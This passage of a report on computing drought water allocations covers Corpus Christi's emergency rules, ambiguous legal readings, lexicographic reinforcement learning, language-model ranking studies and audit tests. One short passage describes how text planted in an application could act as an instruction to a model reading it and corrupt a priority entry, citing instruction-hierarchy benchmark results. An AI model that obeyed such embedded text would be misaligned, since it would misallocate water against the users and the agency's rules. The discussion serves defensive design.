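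Big Spring's list also raises Fuller's problem, that following a rule literally can defeat its purpose. The list's stated purpose is to save water for essential health and safety, but it ranks residential use ahead of fire protection. An agent that followed it literally would supply water for baths before it supplied fire hydrants.

### Which class does an apartment building belong to?

The first version of the Corpus Christi plan treated apartment buildings as businesses. Nicole Harmon of the Corpus Christi Apartment Association told the council that apartment residents would get about a quarter as much water as other residents (KRIS 6 News, *Apartment residents could get less water than homeowners*). Apartment owners wanted residential status, but a water department spokesman said the buildings would get a better baseline as commercial customers (KRIS 6 News, *city council delays crucial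 vote on level 1 water emergency plan*).

Both claims can be true, because most of the city's apartment properties have one shared meter. Suppose a building has 100 apartments that have each been using 2,000 gallons a month.

| How the city treats the building | Gallons a month for the building | Gallons per apartment |
|---|---|---|
| One home | 6,000 | 60 |
| A business, with a baseline from past use | 150,000 | 1,500 |
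| 100 homes | 600,000 | 6,000 |

The spokesman's claim is correct if residential status would make the whole building one home, but Harmon's is correct if each apartment counts as a home. One property manager asked for the latter when he proposed allocations "on a per-door basis". In this example, the apartments have to cut their already low use by a quarter, while a typical house nearby does not have to cut at all.

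An agent might not have noticed the problem, because the landlord holds a commercial account and the record matches a class exactly, with no field missing. A check on outcomes would be more likely to find it, such as one that compares gallons per home across classes and flags a gap of 1,500 to 6,000.

The council delayed its final vote by two weeks over this question. It then gave multi-family buildings their own class, but still based each building's allocation on past use, now measured from 2023 to 2025. It also left the multi-family and wholesale baselines open for review once those customers supply more data.

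### Facts that change within weeks

The emergency declaration would depend on a forecast, and the forecast kept changing. In April the city expected to declare an emergency in September 2026. After rain in May it moved the date to December (KEDT, *Level 1 Water Emergency projection moved to December*, 2026). On 23 June it moved the date again, to September 2027. The City of Corpus Christi's *Corpus Christi Water Provides Update on Level 1 Water Emergency Projections* attributes this change to rain and new groundwater wells. By August the reservoirs had recovered enough for the council to ease the existing restrictions after 596 days, according to Rackley's *Corpus Christi ends 18-month Stage 3 water restrictions* (2026).

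Waiting resolved that doubt, which no lawyer could have done. An agent should therefore keep recomputing a forecast-based cut until the last date it can issue the order in time.

Rounding can also determine who pays a surcharge. The city's bills round water use to the nearest 1,000 gallons. If the city based the surcharge on the rounded figure, a home that used 6,400 gallons would pay nothing extra, and one that used 6,600 would pay as though it had gone over by 1,000.

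Even the arithmetic in a rule can contain an error. The published copy of Big Spring's plan includes an example wholesale baseline that lists 914 for July 2021, but the five-year total printed beside it is correct only if that figure is 314. An agent that used the printed total would allocate 195 units for July, while one that added up the yearly figures would allocate 285.

### The plants that paid for an exemption

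Since 2018, large industrial customers in Corpus Christi have been able to pay 31 cents per 1,000 gallons to avoid drought surcharges. Eight companies, including Valero and Citgo, joined the programme. The City of Corpus Christi's *What You Need to Know About A Potential Level 1 Water Emergency* says that the fee does not exempt them from the 25 percent cut. It also says that the city will not penalise customers or shut off their water for exceeding an allocation, which leaves surcharges as the means of enforcement.

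The rules are unclear on whether paying the fee also exempts a plant from those surcharges. The City of Corpus Christi's *Drought Contingency Plan*, adopted in 2025, imposes surcharges only on "non-exempt" large accounts in an emergency. The city's summary of the rules approved in June lists surcharges for large accounts and does not mention the exemption. If the older wording still governs, a plant that paid the fee would have to cut its water use but would pay no surcharge if it didn't.

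On 3 November voters approved Proposition B, which ends the exemption. The change will not take effect for at least five years, according to Baddour, Salazar and Cihak (2026), in *Corpus Christi Approves Water Charges for Industrial Giants*. Under the 2025 plan, the city must give the participating companies five years' notice before it can repeal the programme. The city has given formal notice, as Clow reported in *Corpus Christi puts large water users on notice after Prop B passes* (2026). An agent that removed the exemption on election night would have started billing these companies about five years too early.

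### Computing more than one answer

When a rule has two defensible readings, an agent could adopt the likelier one. If that turned out to be wrong, however, it would have made the same mistake for every user on every day of the drought. It can limit the damage by finding out how much the readings have in common:

1. List the defensible readings and the legal source for each.
2. Compute the whole allocation under each reading.
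3. Give each user the smallest amount that any of the readings provides.
4. Hold the remaining supply, or assign it provisionally.
5. Refer the question to a person with the authority to answer it, with a deadline.

If *x*ᵢʳ is what user *i* receives under reading *r*, the amount to deliver at once is

*m*ᵢ = the smallest *x*ᵢʳ over all readings *r*.

These amounts always fit within the supply. No user receives more than under, say, the first reading, and the first reading's allocation already fits.

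In the example of the 60-unit river, suppose it is unclear whether the law ranks users by purpose or by date.

| | Homes | Factory | Farm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use preference | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Seniority | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Deliver at once | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Only 20 units are allocated the same way under both readings. They go to the factory, because it comes second in both orders. The other 40 all go to the homes under use preference, but under seniority 30 go to the farm and 10 to the factory.

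This result would be hard to defend to a family with no drinking water. But if the law guarantees the homes a floor of 10 units under either reading, seniority gives 10 to the homes, 20 to the factory and 30 to the farm. The agent can then deliver 10 to the homes and 20 to the factory immediately, leaving only 30 units in dispute. The floor must come from the law, which TCEQ's exemption for Texas cities did not.

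When two readings of the law give more similar allocations, less of the supply is in dispute. Suppose Corpus Christi's homes use 14 million gallons a day and its large plants use 32 million, and the city has to cut the total by a quarter, to 34.5 million. A pro rata cut to actual use gives the homes 10.5 million and the plants 24 million. If homes come first, they keep 14 million and the plants get 20.5 million. Under both readings, the homes get at least 10.5 million and the plants at least 20.5 million, so the agent could deliver those 31 million gallons without deciding which reading is right. About a tenth of the supply would remain in dispute.

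The method also works for money. In a Stage 3 drought, one section of Corpus Christi's 2025 plan charges non-exempt large accounts $12 for each 1,000 gallons over a threshold, and another charges $6. If a plant went 10 million gallons over, an agent could bill the $60,000 that both sections support and ask an official about the other $60,000.

Adding a reading to the list can reduce but never increase the amount on which all the readings agree. In the 60-unit example, adding pro rata sharing would reduce that amount from 20 units to 18. A company's lawyers could exploit this by proposing far-fetched readings until the list agreed on almost nothing. A reading should therefore go on the list only if a lawyer for the agency can point to text that supports it and no binding court decision has rejected it. Treating a 100-apartment building as one home, which gives each apartment 60 gallons, would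 probably fail that test.

The agent also has to check that the river can supply the shared amounts. If the factory depended on water that the homes return to the river upstream, giving the homes nothing could leave the factory short too. The agent would find this by running the amounts through the river model again.

### What happens to the disputed water

Holding water back is a curtailment, so the agent needs a legal power to do it. It also does harm under every reading, because each day that the agent holds the 40 disputed units, it denies them to whoever turns out to have the right to them. Meanwhile, the homes get only the water they would get under seniority, and the farm gets only what use preference would leave it.

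This objection is weaker where there is a reservoir, because the agent can store the water and release it after the decision. An orchard may be able to wait a few days, but a family can't go without drinking water. On a river without storage, water the agent withholds flows past the users and may reach the sea. Grid operators can't store disputed electricity on the wires, and nobody can recover an hour when a radio channel went unused.

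If the supply won't keep, assigning it provisionally is usually better than holding it back. Under one reading, the homes should get all 40 units, and under the other, the farm should get 30 and the factory 10. Neither reading supports an equal split, even though it may look fair.

The body that makes the rules should adopt a default before the drought, such as serving the user who would otherwise suffer the harm hardest to undo. The agent should apply that default rather than choose the provisional winner by its own estimate of need, which would amount to writing a new use preference. It should also record how much each user lost under the default, so that officials can work out what each user is owed if a court later chooses the other reading.

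### Deadlines and reviewers

The deadline for an official's decision depends on how long the users can wait. Suppose homes have two days of water in tanks, an orchard can go six days without irrigation, and water takes 12 hours to arrive after an order. An official then has 36 hours to decide. Dow had 41 days of water in storage when it made its 2012 priority call on the Brazos River, so a week of legal review would have done it little harm. In the 2021 Texas blackout, grid operators had nine minutes to act. When a decision has to be that fast, officials must settle any doubt about the rules beforehand.

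Corpus Christi's plan shows how a review process can put the burden of delay on the wrong person. A customer who wants an exemption must apply within five days of a new drought stage. The chief operating officer of the water department or a designee then reviews the request, but the plan sets no deadline for a decision. Exemptions are not retroactive, so the applicant must comply while waiting. Appeals go to the chief operating officer, whose decision is final, so the same person may judge a case twice.

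Hospitals would depend on this kind of judgement. Winkelmann said the city could easily waive limits for urgent surgery but would consider other requests case by case. "We're not experts in operating hospitals," he told the council. An agent that referred a hospital's request to him would need to attach the hospital's own evidence, or he would have little basis for a decision.

Reviewers may also approve whatever a computer proposes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot do the checking that the policies require. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported a more encouraging result in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of child-welfare hotline staff who saw a computed risk score for each call. Staff were less likely to follow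 the score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could compare the score with the caller's account, whereas an official who sees only the agent's recommendation has nothing to check it against.

The Corpus Christi council could not review the plan properly without seeing its consequences. Staff presented 53 pages of proposals, and council members raised no concerns about the 25 percent rate. A week later they unanimously postponed the vote because they did not know how the city would enforce the limits. "It's very difficult to vote on something where you don't know the end result," one member said. Members learned of the apartment problem because the owners complained.

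An agent's referral should show what each user would get under each reading of the rule, without marking one option as recommended. It should also state the deadline and what will happen if nobody answers. The affected users should see the referral too, since they are most likely to spot a mistake.

An agency can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by adding test cases with known errors. Suppose a reviewer catches six of ten planted errors, and the agent makes ten real errors in a season. If the real errors are equally hard to spot, about four will get through. A high approval rate is much weaker evidence of inattention, because the agent may have been right.

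### Defaults, reversible cuts and hearings

A fixed default is fast, and anyone can check it. Corpus Christi's default of 6,000 gallons a month per home requires no judgement about individual households, but it suits some badly. Someone who lives alone gets 200 gallons a day, while a family of four gets only 50 gallons each, slightly less than the 55 gallons per person that Californians may claim for health and safety. One resident told the council that her household of four had just been billed for about 10,000 gallons, even though she had let a magnolia tree die rather than water it. A default based on the number of people would be fairer, but the city would have to collect and verify that number.

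When the agent is unsure of the facts, a reversible cut works well because officials can undo it when a better measurement arrives. A surcharge is the easiest to reverse, since the city can refund it, but a customer who can afford it may keep using the water. Closing a valve is certain to save the water but can do lasting damage. In E&E News' *Parched Corpus Christi threatens to cut off water to refineries*, Winkelmann described shutting off a plant as a last resort. The city later promised not to shut off customers for exceeding their allocations. A former regional director of the water department suggested limiting the hours of supply or rotating it among districts, as a Texas utility rotates power cuts. Each interruption would be short, but even a short one could be serious for a dialysis clinic.

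Hearings are best for questions of meaning and class, because one answer can settle many later cases. But they can be too slow for questions about a forecast, which may change before the hearing ends. The Corpus Christi council took five weeks to get from its first scheduled vote to final approval, and in that time the forecast date of the emergency moved by three months.

Officials can also act first and hold the hearing soon afterwards. TCEQ did this with its August order on the Nueces estuary, which the commissioners reviewed 15 days later. If the law allows it, an agent could likewise issue a provisional cut that lapses unless an official confirms it by a set date. The agency would have to decide in advance what replaces a lapsed cut, since restoring everyone's full supply could take water from a senior user who needs it.

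Corpus Christi has time to do better than that, because under the June forecast it has until September 2027 to obtain a legal opinion on section 11.039 and decide how much water an apartment should get. It can do both while it still has water to supply.

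## Can a learning or language-model agent be relied on to keep the order?

An agency should not rely on a learning agent or a language model alone to keep a legal order of priority. Learning agents have guarantees that hold only under conditions a developer usually can't check. Language models have made many mistakes when researchers asked them to rank people or follow ranked instructions. Both can still be useful if a fixed program computes the allocation and rejects any plan that breaks the rules. However, that program can't detect when someone has misread a date or put a user in the wrong class.

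### Decisions that depend on each other

Suppose a reservoir holds 60 units at the start of June, and forecasters expect no rain before September. A farmer with a right from 1910 wants 30 units in August. Households with a right from 1990 want 40 units now. A program that applied seniority only to June's requests would give the households all 40, because the farmer isn't asking for water yet. That would leave only 20 units for the farmer in August. To protect the farmer's older right, the program has to limit the households to 30.

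Forecasts add another difficulty. If forecasters expect 10 units of rain in July, the program could give the homes 40 and still plan to have 30 for the farm. If the rain doesn't come, the farm will be 10 units short, and nobody can take the water back from the homes.

Researchers model such problems as a Markov decision process. Its state contains everything the next decision depends on, such as the reservoir level, the month and how much each user has already taken (which affected Dow's seniority on the Brazos). In each state the agent chooses an action, such as releasing water. The system then moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. A policy gives the action for every state. Developers use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to find a policy for a learned controller.

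Let *J*ᵢ(π) be the total reward that class *i* can expect under policy π, for example the water it receives. A constrained decision process sets limits on some totals and maximises another:

maximise *J*₀(π) subject to *J*ᵢ(π) ≥ *b*ᵢ for every protected class *i*.

A lexicographic decision process instead ranks the totals and optimises them one class at a time, starting with *J*₁.

Constraints suit a legal floor, but a ranking is better encoded as a lexicographic order. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *LPPG-RL* that unranked constraints have no solution when they conflict. A ranking still gives an answer because it determines which class gives way.

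### Why a ranking needs several scores

Economists usually score uncertain results with a single number, called utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that one number is enough if a person's preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two prospects.
- **Transitivity:** if *p* is at least as good as *q*, and *q* as good as *r*, then *p* is at least as good as *r*.
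- **Independence:** mixing *p* and *q* with the same chance of a third prospect does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if *q* lies between *p* and *r*, some lottery between *p* and *r* is exactly as good as *q*.

A strict legal order violates the last condition. Let *p* be full supply for a senior farm and a junior factory, *q* full supply for the farm only, and *r* no supply for either. A lottery between *p* and *r* is worse than *q* if it has any chance of *r*, however small, because the farm might go short. If it has no chance of *r*, it is the same as *p*, which is better than *q*. So no lottery between *p* and *r* is exactly as good as *q*.

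In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that if preferences meet the other three conditions without continuity, utilities become vectors, or lists of numbers, which the person compares entry by entry. The theorem does not fix the length of the list, but for an allocating agent the law would. The nine priority groups on the Scott River, for example, would need nine entries.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extended Hausner's theorem to sequences of decisions. They proved that every finite lexicographic process with discounting has a policy that always takes the same action in the same state and is optimal from every starting state. Ordinary single-reward problems also have such a policy, but constrained problems can lack one.

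Suppose a utility can keep a data centre on or cut it off, and keeping it on creates a 10 percent chance of blacking out a hospital. If the program may accept a risk of at most 5 percent, its best policy within that limit is to decide by tossing a coin. A lexicographic program that put the hospital first would cut off the data centre every time. The data centre's operator might dislike that decision, but the utility could explain it by citing a rule.

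The starting conditions also affect what the program does. If the danger exists only on hot days, and half of all days are hot, the average risk is 5 percent and the data centre can always stay on. If hot days become more common, the program must cut it off on some of them, even though each hot day is no more dangerous than before. Shakerinava and colleagues trace these differences to independence, which constrained problems violate but lexicographic ones satisfy.

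Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 a month, a unit delivered in a year counts for 28 percent as much as a unit delivered now. A statute that ranks users by date contains no such factor, so a developer should keep the discount factor close to one or explain why it is lower.

### What strictness costs when the future is uncertain

Shakerinava and colleagues note that in a lexicographic order, even an infinitesimal gain in the first objective outweighs a large gain in the second. This does little harm when the program has an exact figure for the supply, but it can do a great deal of harm when the program is weighing small risks.

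Suppose the reservoir in the earlier example holds 60 units, and there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that a faulty gate will let 30 of them escape before August. If the homes receive 30 units in June and the gate then fails, the farm gets nothing, so its expected shortage is 30 ÷ 10,000 = 0.003 units. If the homes get nothing, the farm gets its 30 units whether or not the gate fails.

| Method | Instruction | Units for homes in June |
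|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Keep the farm's expected shortage at or below 0.002 | 20 |
| Penalty weight | Count a unit of the farm's shortage as 100 of the homes' | 30 |
| Strict order | Minimise the farm's expected shortage first | 0 |
| Order with slack | Keep the farm within 0.01 units of its best result | about 30 |

The strict program denies the homes all their water to reduce the farm's expected loss by 0.003 units, or about 1,000 gallons if a unit is an acre-foot. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000, the gate holds, the farm takes its 30 units in August, and the other 30 units remain in the reservoir even though the homes went without water.

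A strict priority order also makes the lower classes almost irrelevant, because the program compares plans on the second class only when they tie exactly on the first. Plans based on forecasts nearly always differ slightly.

### Slack, thresholds and the statute

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two remedies, slack and thresholds. Slack allows a result slightly worse than the best possible, such as a journey 20 percent slower than the fastest. A threshold is an absolute target, such as arriving within 30 minutes, and improvement beyond it does not count.

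Some laws contain thresholds, such as California's 55 gallons per person per day, but a developer can't freely add one to a seniority rule. If the farm is entitled to 30 units and the program uses a threshold of 25, the homes can take the last five units the farm is owed.

Allowing slack on deliveries has the same problem. Section 11.027 of the Texas Water Code contains no tolerance, so a Texas agent that knowingly left a senior user one unit short to help a junior one would probably break the law. New South Wales law is more flexible, because it requires only that higher-priority categories lose water at a lower rate than lower-priority ones.

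Slack on risk is easier to defend, because Section 11.027 ranks the users but does not specify how remote a danger officials must guard against. Texas also gives senior rights holders no right to a futile call. An official could reasonably conclude that a 1-in-10,000 chance of gate failure does not justify cutting off the homes' water in June. Someone with legal authority should choose and publish the tolerated level of risk, as with the safety buffer in California's drought tool.

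Small amounts of slack can add up if the agent uses them at every decision. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit for one family of learning methods. If the tolerance at each decision is τ and the discount factor is γ, the loss to the first objective approaches at most

τ ÷ (1 − γ).

With a tolerance of 0.01 units and a discount factor of 0.99, a senior claimant could lose up to one unit in total. The proof covers only the top two objectives, so it would not guarantee this limit for the third of nine priority groups.

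### Training an agent to follow an order

Skalse and colleagues developed two families of learning methods. In the first, the agent separately estimates the future reward of each action for each objective. It discards every action whose estimate for the first objective is more than the tolerance below the best, then filters the remaining actions in the same way for the second objective, and so on. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a norm-following agent that selects actions in this way, but with the tolerance set to zero for the last objective.

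The second family of methods adjusts one policy directly. The program improves the first objective on a fast schedule and later objectives on slower ones. If performance on an earlier objective starts to drop, a growing penalty pushes the policy back.

The filtering method provably reaches a lexicographically best policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the rewards are bounded, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The agent must also discount future rewards, unless every policy eventually reaches an end, as a drought season does. The hardest condition to meet is that the tolerance must be smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that developers generally can't know this gap in advance. Taken literally, the condition also excludes exact ties, which are the only cases in which a strict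 order considers the second objective. They presumably meant the smallest nonzero gap.

The tests used three simulated tasks in which safety came first and performance second:

- **Balancing a pole on a cart.** The lexicographic agents learned fairly safe policies. Two of the three avoided unsafe positions more aggressively and earned less reward.
- **Crossing a grid with unsafe squares.** One lexicographic agent was the safest of all the programs tested but earned no reward.
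- **Driving through a busy junction.** Every program had about as many collisions as a driver acting at random, but the programs still got better at reaching the destination.

Skalse and colleagues describe the last result as failing gracefully, because the agents improved the second objective when the first proved too difficult. In a water agency this would be a serious fault, because an agent that could not learn to supply the farm would learn to supply the homes instead, and its rising score for the homes might look like progress.

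These methods also do not guarantee safe behaviour during training, so an agency would have to train the agent in a simulator. The agent would then learn the simulator's errors along with the river's behaviour.

### What later researchers changed

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the penalty method still trades priority order against performance. In their method, the agent first learns the highest-priority task and identifies the actions that are nearly as good as the best one. It then learns the next task using only those actions. All other actions have a probability of zero, so no reward from a lower-priority task can make the agent choose them. This protection also applies during training, but it depends on learned estimates of which actions are harmless to the higher-priority task.

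Tercan and Prabhu found a different fault in older methods that use thresholds, which assume that the value of an action depends only on the current state. But if the farm has a seasonal threshold of 30 units, five more units matter greatly when it has received 20 and not at all when it has received 30. A programmer could add the running total to the state, but the agent would then have many more states to learn.

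They also describe how to use constrained methods for a ranking. The program imposes the first class's requirement, then adds the second class's, and continues down the ranking until no policy can meet them all. This shows how many of the top classes' requirements one policy can meet.

Qiu and colleagues addressed the need to tune thresholds by hand. Their program calculates which change to the policy would help each class, then corrects the junior's preferred change so that it does not hurt a senior. Suppose a policy has two settings. Raising the first helps the senior, while the junior would gain most from lowering the first by 1 and raising the second by 1. The program removes the part that hurts the senior and only raises the second setting. In general it looks for the direction *d* closest to the junior's preferred direction that satisfies

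*g*ᵢ · *d* ≥ 0 for every senior class *i*,

where *g*ᵢ is the direction that helps class *i* most. The inequality uses a straight-line approximation, so it is reliable only for small changes. In simulated two-dimensional navigation, the method outperformed both Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm and one from Skalse and colleagues.

A total also doesn't show how severe a shortage was at its worst. A town that is slightly short of water every day may have the same annual shortage as a town that has none for a week. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) offers a planning method that can rank the largest single cost first and a total cost second. The program has to track the largest cost so far as part of the state.

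These methods make a trained agent more likely to follow a priority order, but their tests involved robots, vehicles and navigation. None of those tests shows that an agent would keep nine classes of water rights in order through a drought worse than any in its training data.

### A language model in a water network

In WaterAdmin, a prototype from Wen and colleagues, a language model only reads descriptions of local events and assigns each zone a water demand level from 0 to 4 for the next two, four or six hours. A separate trained optimiser uses these levels and the current pressures to set the pumps and valves. Wen and colleagues did not let the language model operate the equipment because it might choose physically impossible or poor settings, or respond too slowly.

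The system was tested on a simulated network with 92 demand points. The table shows how often pressure was outside the limits at 13 representative points.

| Controller | Below minimum | Above maximum |
|---|---|---|
| WaterAdmin, six-hour forecast | 15.0 percent | 7.6 percent |
| Trained optimiser without a language model | 17.7 percent | 19.6 percent |
| Simulator's built-in rules | 3.1 percent | 93.5 percent |

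WaterAdmin kept pressure closest to the target overall and used far less energy than the built-in rules. But pressure fell below the minimum only about a fifth as often under those rules as under WaterAdmin, and users experience low pressure as a shortage. Under the simulator's settings, a user at the minimum of 20 pounds per square inch receives only about 58 percent of the water they want.

The forecasting task was also easier than it would be in a real city. A language model had written the event descriptions from the recorded demand, so they contained clues to that demand that a city's calendar might lack. Changing the language model barely changed the results.

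WaterAdmin has no classes of user and no legal priorities. Its objective averages pressure errors across the network, so low pressure at a hospital counts the same as low pressure at a car wash. The experiment supports using a model to read text and an optimiser to control equipment, but it provides no evidence about whether either would keep a legal order.

### Models that rank people

Evidence on using language models to allocate resources comes from homeless services, where caseworkers rank households for scarce housing. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave two small models the questionnaire answers of 1,584 applicants in St. Louis, grouped as single adults, families and young people. The models compared pairs of households, and a standard algorithm combined their choices into a ranking.

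The researchers then repeated the process with the same models and data. Identical rankings have a correlation of 1, and unrelated ones have one near 0. The correlation between runs was only 0.03 to 0.48. Correlations with the city's official scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.22, so the models did not reproduce the ranking officials had adopted.

A separate test gave larger models ten pairs of households. Their answers were fairly consistent when a pair was repeated, but many models favoured the higher-risk household in some pairs and the lower-risk one in others. An agent that allocated resources this way would be switching between two priority rules.

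*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, reported much steadier rankings. Both studies tested Llama 3 8B on the same three groups of households. The correlation between its runs rose from 0.13–0.25 to 0.88–0.92, even though the second study used a measure that usually gives lower figures. The new prompt defined vulnerability and asked for a short reason, and the researchers had revised it to improve consistency. The early results therefore reflected the instructions and procedure as well as the model.

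Even these rankings would be too unstable for legal priorities, which a program can sort by date without any pair changing order between runs. In the best result for families, the correlation was 0.93, so about 3.5 percent of pairs changed order between runs, or roughly 8,500 pairs among 698 families.

The 2026 study also counted circular choices, in which a model puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. The coefficient of consistency is

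ζ = 1 − (circular triples ÷ the largest possible number of circular triples).

It ranged from 0.79 to 0.93 across the housing data and a set of emergency-department patients. For groups of this size, about 2 to 5 of every 100 triples were circular. Qwen, the model with the most stable rankings, also made the most circular choices, so an agency should measure both stability and circularity. Neither measure would reveal a model that was biased against the same people every time.

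All the models that produced full rankings were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, because the researchers kept the confidential data on their own computers. Larger models may be more consistent, but even consistent rankings would not be lawful if they were based on a different definition of need from the statute's.

### Models that follow ranked instructions

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to a priority rule. Models received conflicting instructions with up to 12 levels of authority and were told to obey the higher level in each conflict. A model passed a task only if it satisfied every instruction that should have prevailed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 percent of the 853 tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 percent, although OpenAI had reported scores above 99 percent for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with two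 levels.

Extra levels caused much of the difficulty. When the researchers increased the levels from 6 to 12 but kept the number of instructions that a model had to satisfy the same, accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4, whose score on the coding tasks rose from 15.5 percent with no reasoning to 60.9 percent at the highest setting.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues changed the instructions' authority numbers by up to 3 but kept their order. The correct answers stayed the same, yet 3.7 to 17.1 percent of results switched between pass and fail. A water agent with the same fault could change who gets water because a right dates from 1912 instead of 1910, even though no other right falls between those years.

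These were coding and general office tasks, and newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the scores may understate what models can do at the end of 2026. Training may also help. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes training models on a five-level order, which contains ten pairs of levels. The nine groups on the Scott River would produce 36 pairs, all of which a sorting program handles with one comparison rule.

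An applicant could also include text that a model reading the application treats as an instruction. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, 2026) found that models followed the operator over a conflicting user 84.6 percent of the time on average, but followed the user over conflicting text from a tool, such as a document search, only 69.6 percent of the time. Several models resisted unauthorised actions better than instructions to change factual content. An altered fact could be enough to move an applicant up an allocating agent's queue.

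### Letting the model propose and a fixed program check

The results favour a design in which the language model never decides who gets water. It works like this:

1. The model reads permits, court decrees and users' letters. For each user it proposes a priority date, class, quantity, location and any exception, and it cites the passage behind each entry.
2. An ordinary program rejects entries that have no supporting passage, use a class the law does not contain or conflict with the official register.
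3. A fixed solver computes the allocation from the remaining entries and the encoded rules.
4. A separate checker confirms that the plan fits the supply, respects every floor and contains no priority inversion, and that a legal power covers each cut.
5. If a test fails, the agent issues no order and refers the case to an official.

The solver should produce the same allocation from the same entries every time, provided the developer has specified how it breaks ties. An instruction hidden in a letter can't change the ranking directly, but it may still corrupt an entry.

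A learned controller can work under the same arrangement by proposing releases for the checker to accept or reject. The check has to look ahead, however. In the June example, giving the homes 40 units passes any test of June alone, because the farm has not yet asked for water. The checker should require that

storage after the release + inflow that officials are willing to count on ≥ senior demand for the rest of the season.

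With no inflow, a release of 40 leaves 20 units and fails. A release of 30 leaves exactly the 30 that the farm needs.

### Errors that pass every check

In the earlier example of three users who share 60 units on one river, the farm's right dates from 1910, the factory's from 1950 and the homes' from 1990. If the model misreads the homes' date in a poor scan as 1890, and the official register has no entry to contradict it, the solver gives the homes 40 units, the farm 20 and the factory nothing. This plan fits the supply and follows the order of the dates as read, and the model can cite the page. But the correct allocation gives the farm and the factory 30 units each and the homes nothing.

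An error in a user's class can be even harder to notice, as with Corpus Christi's apartment buildings, whose records matched the commercial class. A model also can't extract a fact that nobody recorded, such as the critical status of many Texas gas sites in 2021.

A low error rate can still produce many mistakes. The Eel River basin had 683 water rights. If a model had to read four facts about each right and got 99 percent of the facts correct, about 27 would be wrong. A wrong date on one large senior right could change the allocation for everyone below it.

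Officials can't reread every document during a drought, but they can use the solver to choose which ones to check. For each doubtful entry, the solver can substitute the most plausible alternative, recompute the allocation, and measure how much water moves. Changing the homes' date from 1890 to 1990 moves 40 of the 60 units, so someone should check the original record before the agency cuts off the factory.

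## How can others check that the agent obeyed the law?

An auditor has to check three things separately: that programmers encoded the law correctly, that the program used accurate data, and that people carried out its orders. A failure in any one of them can deprive a user who should have had priority. TCEQ's 2012 order on the Brazos relied on a wrong rule. In the 2021 blackout, Texas utilities had incomplete data on which gas sites were critical. In August 2022, about 80 water users on California's Shasta River kept pumping after the State Water Board ordered them to stop.

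### A test for priority inversion

A test that only compares priority dates raises false alarms on a branching river. Legal Planet's *Developing a Decision-Support Framework for Curtailment* reports that in the 2012–16 drought, the State Water Board generally compared supply and demand for a whole watershed, then assigned the shortfall to the most junior users. That calculation can warn of a shortage, but it doesn't reliably show who must legally stop taking water, because it ignores each user's location.

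An auditor should therefore report a priority inversion only if all of these are true:

- A senior user is short.
- A junior user is receiving more than any floor or exemption protects.
- Some of the junior's water could reach the senior without taking any from users who rank above the senior.
- The senior could use the extra amount.

The last condition rules out futile calls, such as sending Dow a trickle too small for its pumps.

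On a river without return flow, the auditor can check physical access using only the supply limits. Each limit applies at one point on the river and covers all the users above it. Water can move from a junior user to a senior user if there is unused water at every point whose limit covers the senior but not the junior.

On the invented river that Lord and colleagues used to test DWRAT, A3 was short of water while A5, which is junior to A3, had a full supply. This check finds no inversion there, because the limit on A3's headwater sub-basin covers A3 but not A5, and A3 had already used all the water in that sub-basin. The result would be different if the program had let A9, a user junior to A5 on another tributary, keep all 5.6 units available there, leaving A5 with 5.6 of the 8 units it wanted. The only limit that covers A5 is the one at the mouth, which also covers A9, so 2.4 units could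 move from A9 to A5 without breaking any limit, and the plan would contain an inversion.

Return flow, pipelines and shared power lines make this shortcut unreliable. The auditor can instead keep everyone who outranks the senior at their current supply and use a solver to find the most the senior could receive if everyone else's supply could change. If that maximum exceeds the senior's allocation by more than the meters' margin of error, the plan contains an inversion.

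### Tests that need no known answer

Nobody has an answer key for a real river in a real drought, so metamorphic tests, which compare related cases, are useful here too. For a program that applies seniority, they include:

| Change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Raise a junior's demand | No senior loses water |
| Swap two users' names but not their rights | Each allocation stays with the right |
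| Reorder the input file | Nothing changes |
| Convert acre-feet to gallons | Nothing changes except the units |
| Add water at the top of the river | Nobody receives less |
| Divide one right between two owners | Together they receive the same amount |

On the 60-unit river, a program that wrongly shared water pro rata would fail the first test, because raising the homes' demand from 40 units to 60 would cut the senior farm's allocation from 18 to 15. Lord and colleagues ran something close to the added-water test and found that DWRAT sometimes curtailed more users as the river rose.

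The tester has to allow for return flow. If a junior user diverts more water and returns part of it to the most senior user, someone ranked between them may lawfully lose water. In that case, the most senior user whose supply changes should gain water.

A failed test can also expose a fault in the rule itself, such as Corpus Christi's treatment of apartment buildings.

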